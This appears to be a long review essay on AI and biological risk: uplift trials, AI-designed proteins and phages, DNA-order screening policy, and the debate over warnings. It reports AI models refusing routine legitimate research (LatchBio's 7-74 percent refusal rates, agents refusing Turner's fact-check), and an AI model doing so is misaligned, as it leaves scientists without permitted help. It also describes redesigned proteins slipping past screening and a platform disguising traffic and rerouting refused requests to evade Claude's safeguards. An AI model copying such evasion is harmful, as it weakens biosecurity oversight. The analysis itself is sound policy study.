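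In *LabBench* (September 2026), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon of the company Gamow Labs tested whether AI agents could decide what experiment to do next. They took 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, and gave the agents the information available at the time but not the decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge they needed.

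LabBench does not compare models with people, and its criteria reflect what the laboratory actually did, so an agent could lose points for a different but equally good choice. Still, it suggests that judgment about experiments is a weakness even in very strong models. That judgment would matter to a beginner who could not tell why an experiment had failed.

OpenAI released a test of more basic skills in November. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which an agent must interpret raw data from routine experiments. The tasks include failed experiments and unclear images, which tests based on published papers tend to leave out. This should make the test a better guide to laboratory work than written questions, though it doesn't measure what a person can do with an agent's help.

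Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which working scientists reported using AI a great deal but getting less help from it with laboratory work than with computer work. This fits Active Site's result, although professionals and beginners may struggle for different reasons.

Human trials are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. METR's post argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such trials, since some written tests cost as much to create. It proposes running a large trial about every six months and using quicker written tests for each new model in between.

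After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters did not expect a dramatic change soon. They predicted that about 7 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They had been much too optimistic about AI the first time and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues point out that the models have improved faster on written tests than most forecasters expected.

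## AI-designed proteins and viruses, and the screening of DNA orders

Trials with beginners reveal little about biological design tools, because the users are mostly trained scientists who can already do laboratory work. A useful test would measure what the tools let these scientists make that they couldn't make before. Researchers usually make a batch of designs and count how many work. This shows what is possible, but it doesn't measure uplift, because no equally skilled team attempts the same task without AI.

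### What the tools do for skilled people

The clearest change is that far more designs now work. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) puts the success rate for designing a protein that binds to a chosen target at one in a thousand in 2022 and about one in two in 2025. Someone testing 100 designs would most likely have found none that worked in 2022, but could expect about 50 in 2025. Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species, thinks the higher success rate matters more than any improvement in the best designs, because it lets a small team make progress cheaply.

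Kaelber's main example is a biotechnology company that used AI models to redesign a virus's protein coat for gene therapy. In mice, the redesigned virus carried DNA into 94 percent of the brain's neurons, a result that could eventually help people with conditions such as Huntington's disease. The virus does not cause disease, and the company had removed the genes it needs to copy itself. But Kaelber considers the work comparable to changing which organ or species another virus infects, and thinks governments, companies and some university laboratories could do such work. The project still took months, and manufacturing and animal tests were probably the most expensive steps.

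Some biological AI tools are more worrying than others. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that AlphaFold and similar programs mainly help people understand existing biology. Models that generate new proteins create a more direct problem for DNA suppliers, because their sequences may not resemble anything on a list of known dangers. Models trained on whole genomes can go further and design many parts that have to work together.

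### The first AI-designed viruses

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, have used such genome models to design working viruses. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 of them, all bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria. The team tested 285 designs, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Writes First Functional Virus Genomes from Scratch* (2026), so about one in 18 worked.

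That is far below the success rate for single proteins, but a genome is much harder to design. Even the simplest contains several genes and control sequences that must work together, and a single mutation is often enough to ruin it, as Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* explains. Before this work, there was little evidence that AI could design a working genome.

King and colleagues gave the models a good deal of help. They used versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2 with extra training, and their template was ΦX174, a well-studied phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Some of the new phages infected *E. coli* as well as the natural virus or better. One used a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to the template's, which suggests the models did more than make small edits. A mixture of the phages also overcame resistance in bacteria that the natural virus could not kill, which is useful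 for treating infections with phages.

A human pathogen would be much harder to design than these viruses. ΦX174 has about 5,400 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, while the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000. The phages in this experiment only had to infect bacteria in a laboratory, whereas a pandemic virus has to enter human cells, survive the immune system and spread to other people. Researchers have no quick and safe way to test a batch of designs for all of that. The experiments that gave Evo 2 extra training on human viruses improved its predictions but did not produce a virus.

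Kaelber thinks AI tools can already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways, but can't invent a new virus from nothing. The phages fit the second claim, since they followed a natural template. The first claim is harder to accept on Kaelber's evidence, which involves a company full of specialists rather than moderately skilled users.

### From order to decision

Whatever tool produced a design, someone still has to make the DNA, usually a company that takes orders for it. The company confirms who the customer is and uses screening software to compare the sequence, stretch by stretch, with a database of "sequences of concern" linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds no match, the company can make the DNA and ship it.

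If the company finds a match, it first has to check whether the sequence is an ordinary gene that harmless organisms share. If not, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the material, for instance by asking about their institution and project. The company may still ship the order if the use is legitimate, such as vaccine research that requires parts of a dangerous virus. Otherwise it can refuse the order and report it.

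The effectiveness of screening depends heavily on the length of the DNA stretches a company checks and the list of dangerous sequences it checks them against. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 American framework required suppliers to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, and the government had planned to reduce this to 50 in October 2026. With shorter stretches, software can recognize smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but staff may have to review more accidental matches. Wheeler warned in 2024 that companies were compiling their own lists, so a customer could try several companies in the hope that one would not flag the order.

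### The redesigned proteins

Many of the experts NTI interviewed in 2023 worried that AI could disguise a harmful protein from screening software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team at Microsoft and its partners, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) and found that thousands of redesigned proteins got past existing screening systems. They had generated more than 75,000, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

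They then worked on a fix with four DNA synthesis companies, according to co-author Eric Horvitz's page on *The Paraphrase Project*. NTI reports that the updated software caught 72 percent of the variants on average, and 97 percent of those most likely to keep their function. More than a quarter of the variants still got through, though many of those probably would not have worked. The 97 percent figure is the better guide to the remaining danger, but it depends on computer predictions of which variants would work, and GlobalSpec notes that the team did not know how the proteins would perform in reality.

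The study therefore found a gap in screening but did not show that anyone could use it to make a working weapon. It also dealt with individual proteins, which can't spread from person to person as a virus can. Zakaria and colleagues cite later tests in which suppliers and updated software still missed some dangerous orders.

One response is to develop software that estimates what a sequence does instead of only checking what it looks like. Google DeepMind is trying another approach, SynthID Bio, which adds a hidden mark to AI-generated proteins without impairing them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept. Like NTI's signed design record, SynthID Bio can help only with designs from tools that use it.

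### Why so many organizations recommend screening

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins the history of screening in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private developers had written screening software by the mid-2000s. When the biosecurity organizations needed a recommendation on AI, they could recommend screening, which companies had already tried.

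Screening DNA orders also lets people who disagree about AI agree on a safeguard. A supplier can stop a dangerous order whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, designed the sequence with a specialized tool or copied it from a scientific paper. Suppliers can refuse each new order even after people have downloaded a model and its developer can no longer recall it. Most biologists would notice screening less than limits on their data or publications.

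Screening DNA orders puts companies at a cost disadvantage, and the industry has largely supported making it mandatory. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), of the Johns Hopkins Center, consider this unusual in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, but warn that large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones, so badly written rules could protect large companies from competition. They count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The count includes letters, reports and unpassed bills, so it is stronger evidence of increased attention to screening than of increased protection.

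The argument that DNA synthesis is the best place to intervene is sensible, but the agreement behind it is less independent than it looks. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the view to "researchers" and cite a Sentinel Bio post on lessons from evaluating more than 200 other physical chokepoints. Sentinel Bio funds NTI's managed-access work and has made screening one of its own priorities.

### The American policy of November 2026

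The replacement for the 2024 framework, still missing in July, finally appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the White House again used research funding to enforce the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

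- put orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening system that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test whether screening systems catch dangerous orders. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation could count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

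*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (roughly, "The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) summarizes reactions gathered by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt also welcomed the policy, but he thought some important terms were vague and worried about orders too short for the rules to cover.

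The policy's largest gap is that it applies only to federally funded buyers. Federally funded scientists usually work under institutional oversight and are probably among the buyers least likely to plan an attack. The policy will do most for public safety if it leads suppliers to screen everyone else too, as Esvelt hopes it will. NTI points out that nothing requires suppliers to do so, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

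Bench-top synthesis machines create a separate problem because they make DNA in the customer's laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Federal guidance had already recommended that manufacturers build in a check for dangerous sequences, according to *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Under the new policy, grantees must buy machines that will not run a job unless a verified screening system has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that this requirement covers only new machines. Many older ones are in use, and the government encourages but does not require manufacturers to take them back.

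Congress could extend screening to the private market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would have the commerce secretary write rules requiring gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). NTI endorsed the bill and now wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, early in the next session. Neither bill is law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them.

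### Suppliers beyond the reach of the law

Other governments are also relying mostly on guidance or unfinished legislation. The table combines Mehta and Hopkins's international review with the new American policy.

| Place | Measure | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy, November 2026 | A condition of federal research funding, introduced in stages until October 2027 |
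| European Union | Proposed biotechnology law, December 2025 | Not yet in force; would cover all companies that make or sell synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance, October 2024 | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Not in force; stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening policy | Some major suppliers, including BGI, screen under the industry group's standards |

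European adoption is expected in 2027. California has a gene synthesis law for its public universities, and legislators there and in New York have proposed broader requirements.

IBBIS, the Geneva organization that NTI set up, has identified more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 have screening that outsiders can identify. More than a tenth of orders may be screened, because the largest companies do screen and others may do so without saying so. But an attacker may need only one careless supplier, so the smaller companies matter even if they sell little.

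IBBIS also interviewed people in 15 African countries, where researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, which they attributed largely to a lack of clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues think many suppliers have never been given a reason to screen. They would start with basic checks and affordable software, because they worry that standards written for the most advanced companies would discourage others from taking part.

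Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to influence foreign suppliers, since the United States buys roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. They think regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. This estimate may be too high for the November policy, because a foreign company could screen only its federally funded American customers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through, which will take some care if governments publish lists of approved suppliers.

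### Whether existing defenses are enough

The *Science* study did not alarm everyone. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organization that collects expert comments for journalists, thought it most important that researchers had recognized the problem early. DNA companies already had screening software, and the study showed that they could improve it. Some biologists who have designed synthetic viruses are more dismissive of the wider threat. As Kaelber describes their view, virus design is so difficult that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and even a hostile government would struggle to assemble the expertise to make a designed virus.

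Security specialists seem more worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70 percent thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of a bioweapon or would do so within two or three years. The survey measures opinion, and many of these experts may know little about virology.

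The better answer to the skeptics is that the defenses are limited. A software patch helps only at companies that screen orders and install it, and most known suppliers have no visible screening. The need for expertise also protects us less as more designs work on the first attempt. These limits make it risky to rely on defenses that cover only part of the market, though they don't show that an attack is likely.

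Kaelber takes a middle position, arguing that AI-assisted threats in the near term will mostly resemble ones we already face, so the main defense is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI. Gronvall similarly considers screening necessary but only "one of many tools," since people can alter pathogens without ordering a complete set of synthetic genes. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

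## Whether the biosecurity warnings outran the evidence

The biosecurity organizations began warning about AI before anyone had measured how much it helps people do biology. A fair judgment of each warning depends on the evidence available in the month it appeared. Three of the four main warnings were mostly about the future, and two of those included admissions of how little existing models could do. In January 2026, the Bulletin made the clearest claim about the present, and that claim is the hardest to support.

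### Four warnings and their dates

| Warning | Key phrase | Present or future | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues for NTI, October 2023 | "Soon, some AI-bio capabilities also could be exploited by malicious actors" | Mainly future | Expert opinion, and a class exercise with no comparison group |
| Bloomfield and colleagues at the Center, August 2024 | The ingredients of highly concerning models "may already exist or soon will" | Future | Two small trials that found no significant benefit; early AI models of DNA |
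| NTI's forum, July 2025 | Designing worse pathogens "could be feasible within the next few years" | Mainly future | Models that outscored virologists on a written test; no large laboratory trial |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, January 2026 | "the risk of harm from misuse of AI tools has increased" | Present | AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria; redesigned proteins that got past screening; one very small laboratory trial |

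In October 2023, NTI warned about agents that are new or worse than anything in nature. Carter and colleagues made one claim about the present, that AI was "already lowering barriers to engineering biology," but it concerned biology in general, not weapons. They also wrote that an attacker would still need money, facilities, materials and laboratory skill, and that language models were unlikely to produce designs that weren't already in the published literature. This was a reasonable summary of expert opinion, and nobody had better evidence.

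NTI weakened its warning by writing "soon" instead of giving a date. Three years later, researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but nobody appears to have reported an AI-designed human pathogen worse than the natural ones. A reader in 2023 could fairly have expected "soon" to mean less than three years.

The Center was more explicit about the limits of existing AI. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the best models produced only a blurry picture of new bacterial genomes and that laboratories still had to check every design. Models trained only on natural pathogens might never design anything very different from them, and scientists had no automated way to make and test new pathogens in large numbers. They based their warning on the expectation that better data and laboratory robots would remove these limits. The warning did not go beyond the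 evidence, though the Center asked for a law before anyone had shown the danger.

By July 2025 the evidence had changed. OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists on questions in their own specialties, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against weapons work. Anthropic called this a "precautionary decision," prompted by the model's improved test results. NTI's signatories wrote that AI advances "increase the risk" of a release, but they treated designing whole virus genomes as a capability of future models. Within months, researchers had used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, so on this point the signatories' warning did not outrun the evidence.

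Their forecast for more dangerous pathogens will be hard to check because they wrote that misuse could become feasible if the world failed to develop sufficient guardrails. If no misuse has occurred by 2028, they could attribute that to the guardrails rather than to an error in the forecast.

The Bulletin claimed that the risk had grown in 2025 because AI tools had few safeguards and surprise favors an attacker. Both were just as true a year earlier, so neither explains an increase, and the claim rests on the tools having become more capable. That probably did raise the risk a little, but the Bulletin had no evidence of how much. The best hands-on evidence then available was *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, and it was inconclusive. Active Site's much larger trial, published the next month, found that AI had not helped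 beginners finish the core tasks.

The stronger claim appears in the longer article on biology. The board's main statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was more careful and described AI-aided design of new pathogens as a "potential."

### Press releases and headlines

News coverage often made the danger sound more immediate than the organizations did. *Nuclear Threat Initiative says urgent steps needed to manage AI dangers* (Harley, 2023) described scientists calling for action on threats "being generated by artificial intelligence," whereas NTI had mostly written about what AI could do later. But NTI had encouraged this with its own press release, *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*.

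Press coverage of the Center was more careful in 2024. TIME reported near the start of its article that existing models probably did not contribute substantially to the risk, and Axios presented similar doubts before the Center's proposals. In January 2026, by contrast, Live Science's headline described AI and mirror life, in the present tense, as threatening humanity.

Some of the most dramatic language came from politicians. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that then Vice President Kamala Harris feared that biological weapons made with AI might threaten "the very existence of humanity." None of the organizations' four main warnings went that far about AI. Their urgency was mainly about how soon governments should act, which readers can easily mistake for a claim that an attack is close.

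### The skeptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough skeptical review, came out four months after the Center's article. It examined the public evidence on the two routes to harm: getting information through language models and designing new agents with biological tools. Its writers came from universities, a research institute and two companies that build language models, Cohere and Mistral AI. The companies have an interest in lighter rules, but readers can check the paper's arguments against the studies it cites.

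Peppin and colleagues found only four studies on language models. The first was the MIT class exercise, in which three groups of three or four students questioned chatbots. The resulting paper concluded that language models would make "pandemic-class agents" easily accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience. That conclusion clearly went beyond the evidence, because the exercise had no comparison group and involved no laboratory work.

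The other three studies, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, did compare AI with the internet. All three involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so they are less independent than they look. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish enough to show whether the result was significant.

Peppin and colleagues objected mainly that these studies covered only information and planning. An attacker also has to obtain materials, make the agent and release it, and the group knew of no study that linked better information to success at those later steps. Without that link, researchers can infer very little about the chance of an attack from a good plan. The group wanted researchers to study the whole process instead.

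Peppin and colleagues were equally doubtful about design tools. Drug designers who used AlphaFold's predicted structures got worse results than with structures measured in experiments, partly because the model cannot account for conditions such as temperature and acidity. Biological data is also expensive to produce, and companies keep much of it private. Peppin and colleagues therefore expected these tools to improve unevenly. They also knew of no case of anyone using one to cause harm.

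Their criticism of computing thresholds applies to the Center's 2024 proposal. A small model can perform as well as a larger one, and a developer could change the share of biological training data so that a model no longer counted as biological. Most design tools also take so little computing power to train that a high threshold would miss them.

Peppin and colleagues sometimes treat the lack of a significant result as evidence that AI makes no meaningful difference, which studies this small cannot show. They also cite, as reassurance, estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for an attack. One of their sources for that number is testimony by Kevin Esvelt, who was warning about the spread of pandemic agents. For people who accept the argument about motive and skill, the small number is the reason to worry about a tool that could increase it.

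Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat," and that dismissing it "would be irresponsible." The Center had said almost the same about existing models that August. But the Center wanted mandatory tests, while Peppin and colleagues warned governments against requiring tests that nobody had shown to be valid.

The review was also soon out of date. By the time Peppin and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2025, o3 had come out. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that by April of that year OpenAI expected its models to reach a level that could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. The essay calls this a reversal, but OpenAI was describing a level its models were approaching and had not yet reached. Its forecast is still consistent with a future risk, though a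 much nearer one.

Skeptics in 2026 have had to explain why high test scores should not alarm people. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers on what biosecurity tests measure and how far their results are from an estimate of real risk. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked in and around biodefense for about 15 years. The gap the review describes is a serious problem for anyone who bases a warning on test scores alone, though the review doesn't dismiss the field and Turner praises the people who run the tests.

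Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the same problem in the published tests of eight AI companies. Models quickly reached top scores, even on tests meant to measure practical laboratory skill, and the tests left out many real-world complications. A top score might mean a model is dangerous, or only that the questions have become too easy.

Public health writers tend to start with the physical obstacles. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argues that AI mainly helps people acquire knowledge faster, and that someone still has to grow and handle a pathogen in a laboratory. Jetelina also stresses the trade-off between how easily a virus spreads and how often it kills. Ebola kills a large share of the people it infects but needs close contact to spread, while measles spreads very easily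 but kills a far smaller share.

The point about laboratory work fits the trial results. The trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads is less reassuring, because smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected and still spread well. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center told TIME that AI might find a way around the trade-off, though nobody has shown that it can.

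### The defenders' case

Defenders of the warnings reply that governments can't wait for proof, because the first clear proof might be an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues did not know when dangerous abilities would appear and treated this uncertainty as a reason to start early. Laws and testing methods take years to develop. If governments began only after a model had helped someone make a pandemic virus, the model's weights might already be public and impossible to recall.

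This is a good argument for safeguards that take a long time to build, but it does not establish how strict they should be, and it could justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm is large enough. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes a hypothetical plague created by "an individual with minimal training" and argues that the threat is closer than policymakers assume. The trials with beginners have so far given little support for that scenario.

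The defenders also point out that anyone who relies only on completed trials will always be judging models that have already been replaced. Hong and colleagues, for example, published results in February 2026 on models from mid-2025.

Written tests are much faster, which is why SecureBio defends them. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that they do not capture everything an attacker would face, but argues that they are better evidence than reasoning alone, cost far less than laboratory trials, and can help to rule out a dangerous ability. The last argument was strongest when models scored badly, and is much weaker now that models outscore experts.

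The hardest benchmark questions still give some information about models' abilities. In a RAND paper, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish one model from another, but that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real risks. This makes it harder to dismiss the progress as better performance on easy questions, though the link between those tasks and an actual attack is still a theory.

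Two other RAND writers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), went further than the Bulletin. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published on December 31, 2025, they argued that models already available had increased the danger and that faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier had created a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can acquire practical skills alone. But chemistry differs from virology, and he did it without AI, so the case is better evidence of what written instructions and persistence can do than of what a model adds.

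Other defenders think the trials have studied the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, another EA Forum post, argues that for the worst outcomes, help to experts matters more than help to novices. A reader expected that by 2027 or 2028 the main gains would go to people with ordinary biology or chemistry degrees who are good at using AI. The idea is plausible, and Anthropic's written trials with biologists give it some support, but nobody has yet tested it in a laboratory.

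### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of evidence, drawn from records of its own users, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The report describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no company had published such evidence before. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

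| Subject | What the user wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Help with a grant application for work on making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, but Claude later helped edit documents from the same research |
| Bird flu | Help with planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals, and with data and writing | Filters on stronger models confined the user to Anthropic's weakest ones |
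| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A full grant application on how these viruses evade the immune system | Anthropic's filter did not block it, and the user had a draft in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A catalog of venom molecules and an AI system to optimize them, with the stated aim of finding medicines | The work went ahead largely unhindered |
| Toxins | Computer redesigns of several toxins for a national research program, and progress reports | The work went ahead largely unhindered, though the user asked Claude to keep some descriptions vague |

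The chikungunya request came to light in May 2026 and led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with ties to military institutions. Anthropic does not offer its service in the countries involved, so the platform disguised where its traffic came from. Its developers also built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

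The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. This is the most worrying case because Anthropic thinks the research group probably had physical samples of the virus, although the plan was at a very early stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data and study design. The company's own safeguards are in question, but its estimate is believable because the user could use only older, weaker models.

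Anthropic allowed the venom and toxin work because it had designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons of mass harm, not to stop specialists from studying new molecules with medical uses. It later banned the two accounts for evading its geographic restrictions. In the orthopoxvirus case, the application focused on weakening the virus, which is useful for making vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity.

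None of the five accounts describes a finished weapon, and Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers get around its controls, "not of the imminence" of an attack. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning but says the company does not know whether the research was meant for weapons. The cases show attempts to get covert help with dual-use research, but it is unknown whether any of them was also an attempt to build a weapon.

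The cases also can't show how much AI helped, because there is no record of what the scientists would have achieved without it. They were trained and had institutional support, and writing a grant application in an hour instead of weeks saves time but does not make an experiment work. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

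Much of the coverage left out these distinctions. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons," and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* made a similar claim. The New York Times more carefully described "possible efforts," but its headline implies that Anthropic blocked all of them, when three of the five went largely unhindered until the bans. Even Jetelina, who is skeptical of the larger threat, introduced the cases as examples of people "trying to use AI to do harm," and said the venom project made toxins more harmful without mentioning its medical aim.

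Anthropic has an interest in how people read the cases. It concludes that companies should offer their strongest biology models only to users they have checked, the approach it has already chosen. It also withheld the details outsiders would need to test its account. That was probably right, given the risk to scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but it means the public has to trust the company's selection of five cases from a much larger set.

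### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides are closer on the facts than their language suggests. Most careful writers on both sides accept that AI gives people knowledge faster, that laboratory work remains difficult, and that future models could be more dangerous. They disagree mostly about how to act while the size of the danger is unknown.

Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They want researchers to describe exactly how a model increases the danger, and to test that account, before policy depends on it. The Center puts more of the burden on developers, who would have to submit the most advanced models to independent testing before release. Either standard can become impossible to satisfy, because a skeptic of the warnings can always ask for evidence about one more step between the model and the harm, and a defender of the warnings can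 dismiss every reassuring trial because a newer model has come out.

People also disagree about which users to worry about, and the answer determines which safeguards make sense. If the main danger is a beginner, refusing questions about known weapons should help, and trials like Active Site's are the right evidence. If it is a trained scientist with a laboratory, refusals work badly, because scientists developing vaccines ask the same questions. Anthropic's cases all involve trained scientists with laboratories. They support Michael Montague's view that well-funded groups deserve more attention, and they weaken the skeptics' argument about laboratory skill, since these users already had it, although such users also need AI the least.

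The harm from a false alarm gets too little attention. If the danger turns out to be small, limits on AI tools will have slowed medical research for nothing. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them on 61 routine, legitimate research tasks. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 percent of these tasks. Many refused routine work at least as often as they refused disguised hazards, so their safeguards hinder honest scientists without stopping the people they are meant to stop.

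Turner had a similar experience when using a group of AI agents to fact-check the review on biosecurity tests. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner gave up and checked the paper by hand.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found less cause for concern, because overcautious models mostly refused questions close to dangerous subjects rather than questions about harmless biology. Better definitions of what is dangerous might therefore fix much of the problem. But LatchBio's results suggest that a lot of normal work may fall close to those subjects. Both organizations chose their own test questions, so neither result shows how often refusals interrupt an average biologist.

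Reasonable people can accept the same model of the risk and still disagree about a rule meant to reduce it, as a rough calculation shows. Luca Righetti estimated that AI could add about 12,000 expected deaths a year if it had a large effect on amateurs' abilities. Someone who puts the chance of such an effect at one in ten should expect about 1,200 extra deaths a year, and a rule that prevented a quarter of them would save about 300 lives a year. For someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand, the same rule would save about three, and it could easily cause more deaths than that by delaying a single useful drug.

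### Results that would change minds

Skeptics should become more worried if a large laboratory trial showed that current models helped beginners finish difficult work much more often. A gain of ten percentage points would matter a great deal, because that is the effect Righetti assumed. It would matter even more if AI helped trained biologists complete unfamiliar virology work faster or more often, because existing trials have left out such users. A study that followed the same people from an AI-assisted plan to a harmless laboratory substitute for the real thing would also matter more, because it would test the link Peppin and colleagues found missing. Righetti's model already divides bioterrorism into stages, as Peppin and colleagues wanted, but it needs measurements in place of judgments.

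Defenders of the warnings should become less worried if several trials in a row, each with the newest models and enough participants, found that the models gave little help to either beginners or trained biologists. One such result would not be enough, because the next model might be better. But if models kept improving on written tests for several years while laboratory results stayed flat, the claim that the danger was close would be hard to defend. Such evidence seems to change some minds, since a minority of forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak after Active Site's result.

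Organizations that warn about AI could make this easier by predicting a specific outcome by a specific date, rather than "soon," so that a trial could refute the prediction. For example, they could predict that within five years, beginners with AI will complete a particular set of laboratory tasks twice as often as those without it. Skeptics could name the result that would persuade them to support mandatory testing. AI companies could help both sides by letting a few independent biologists with security clearances examine the full records of cases like Anthropic's, including the ones that turned out to be harmless.

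## The campaign to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands

Nuclear campaigners want a person, never a machine, to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, which is a simpler demand than biosecurity groups have made about AI. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted some version of this principle. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, before most of the campaigning. But the seven have not agreed on what human control means, and none of the nine voted for a United Nations General Assembly resolution demanding it.

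### In the loop and on the loop

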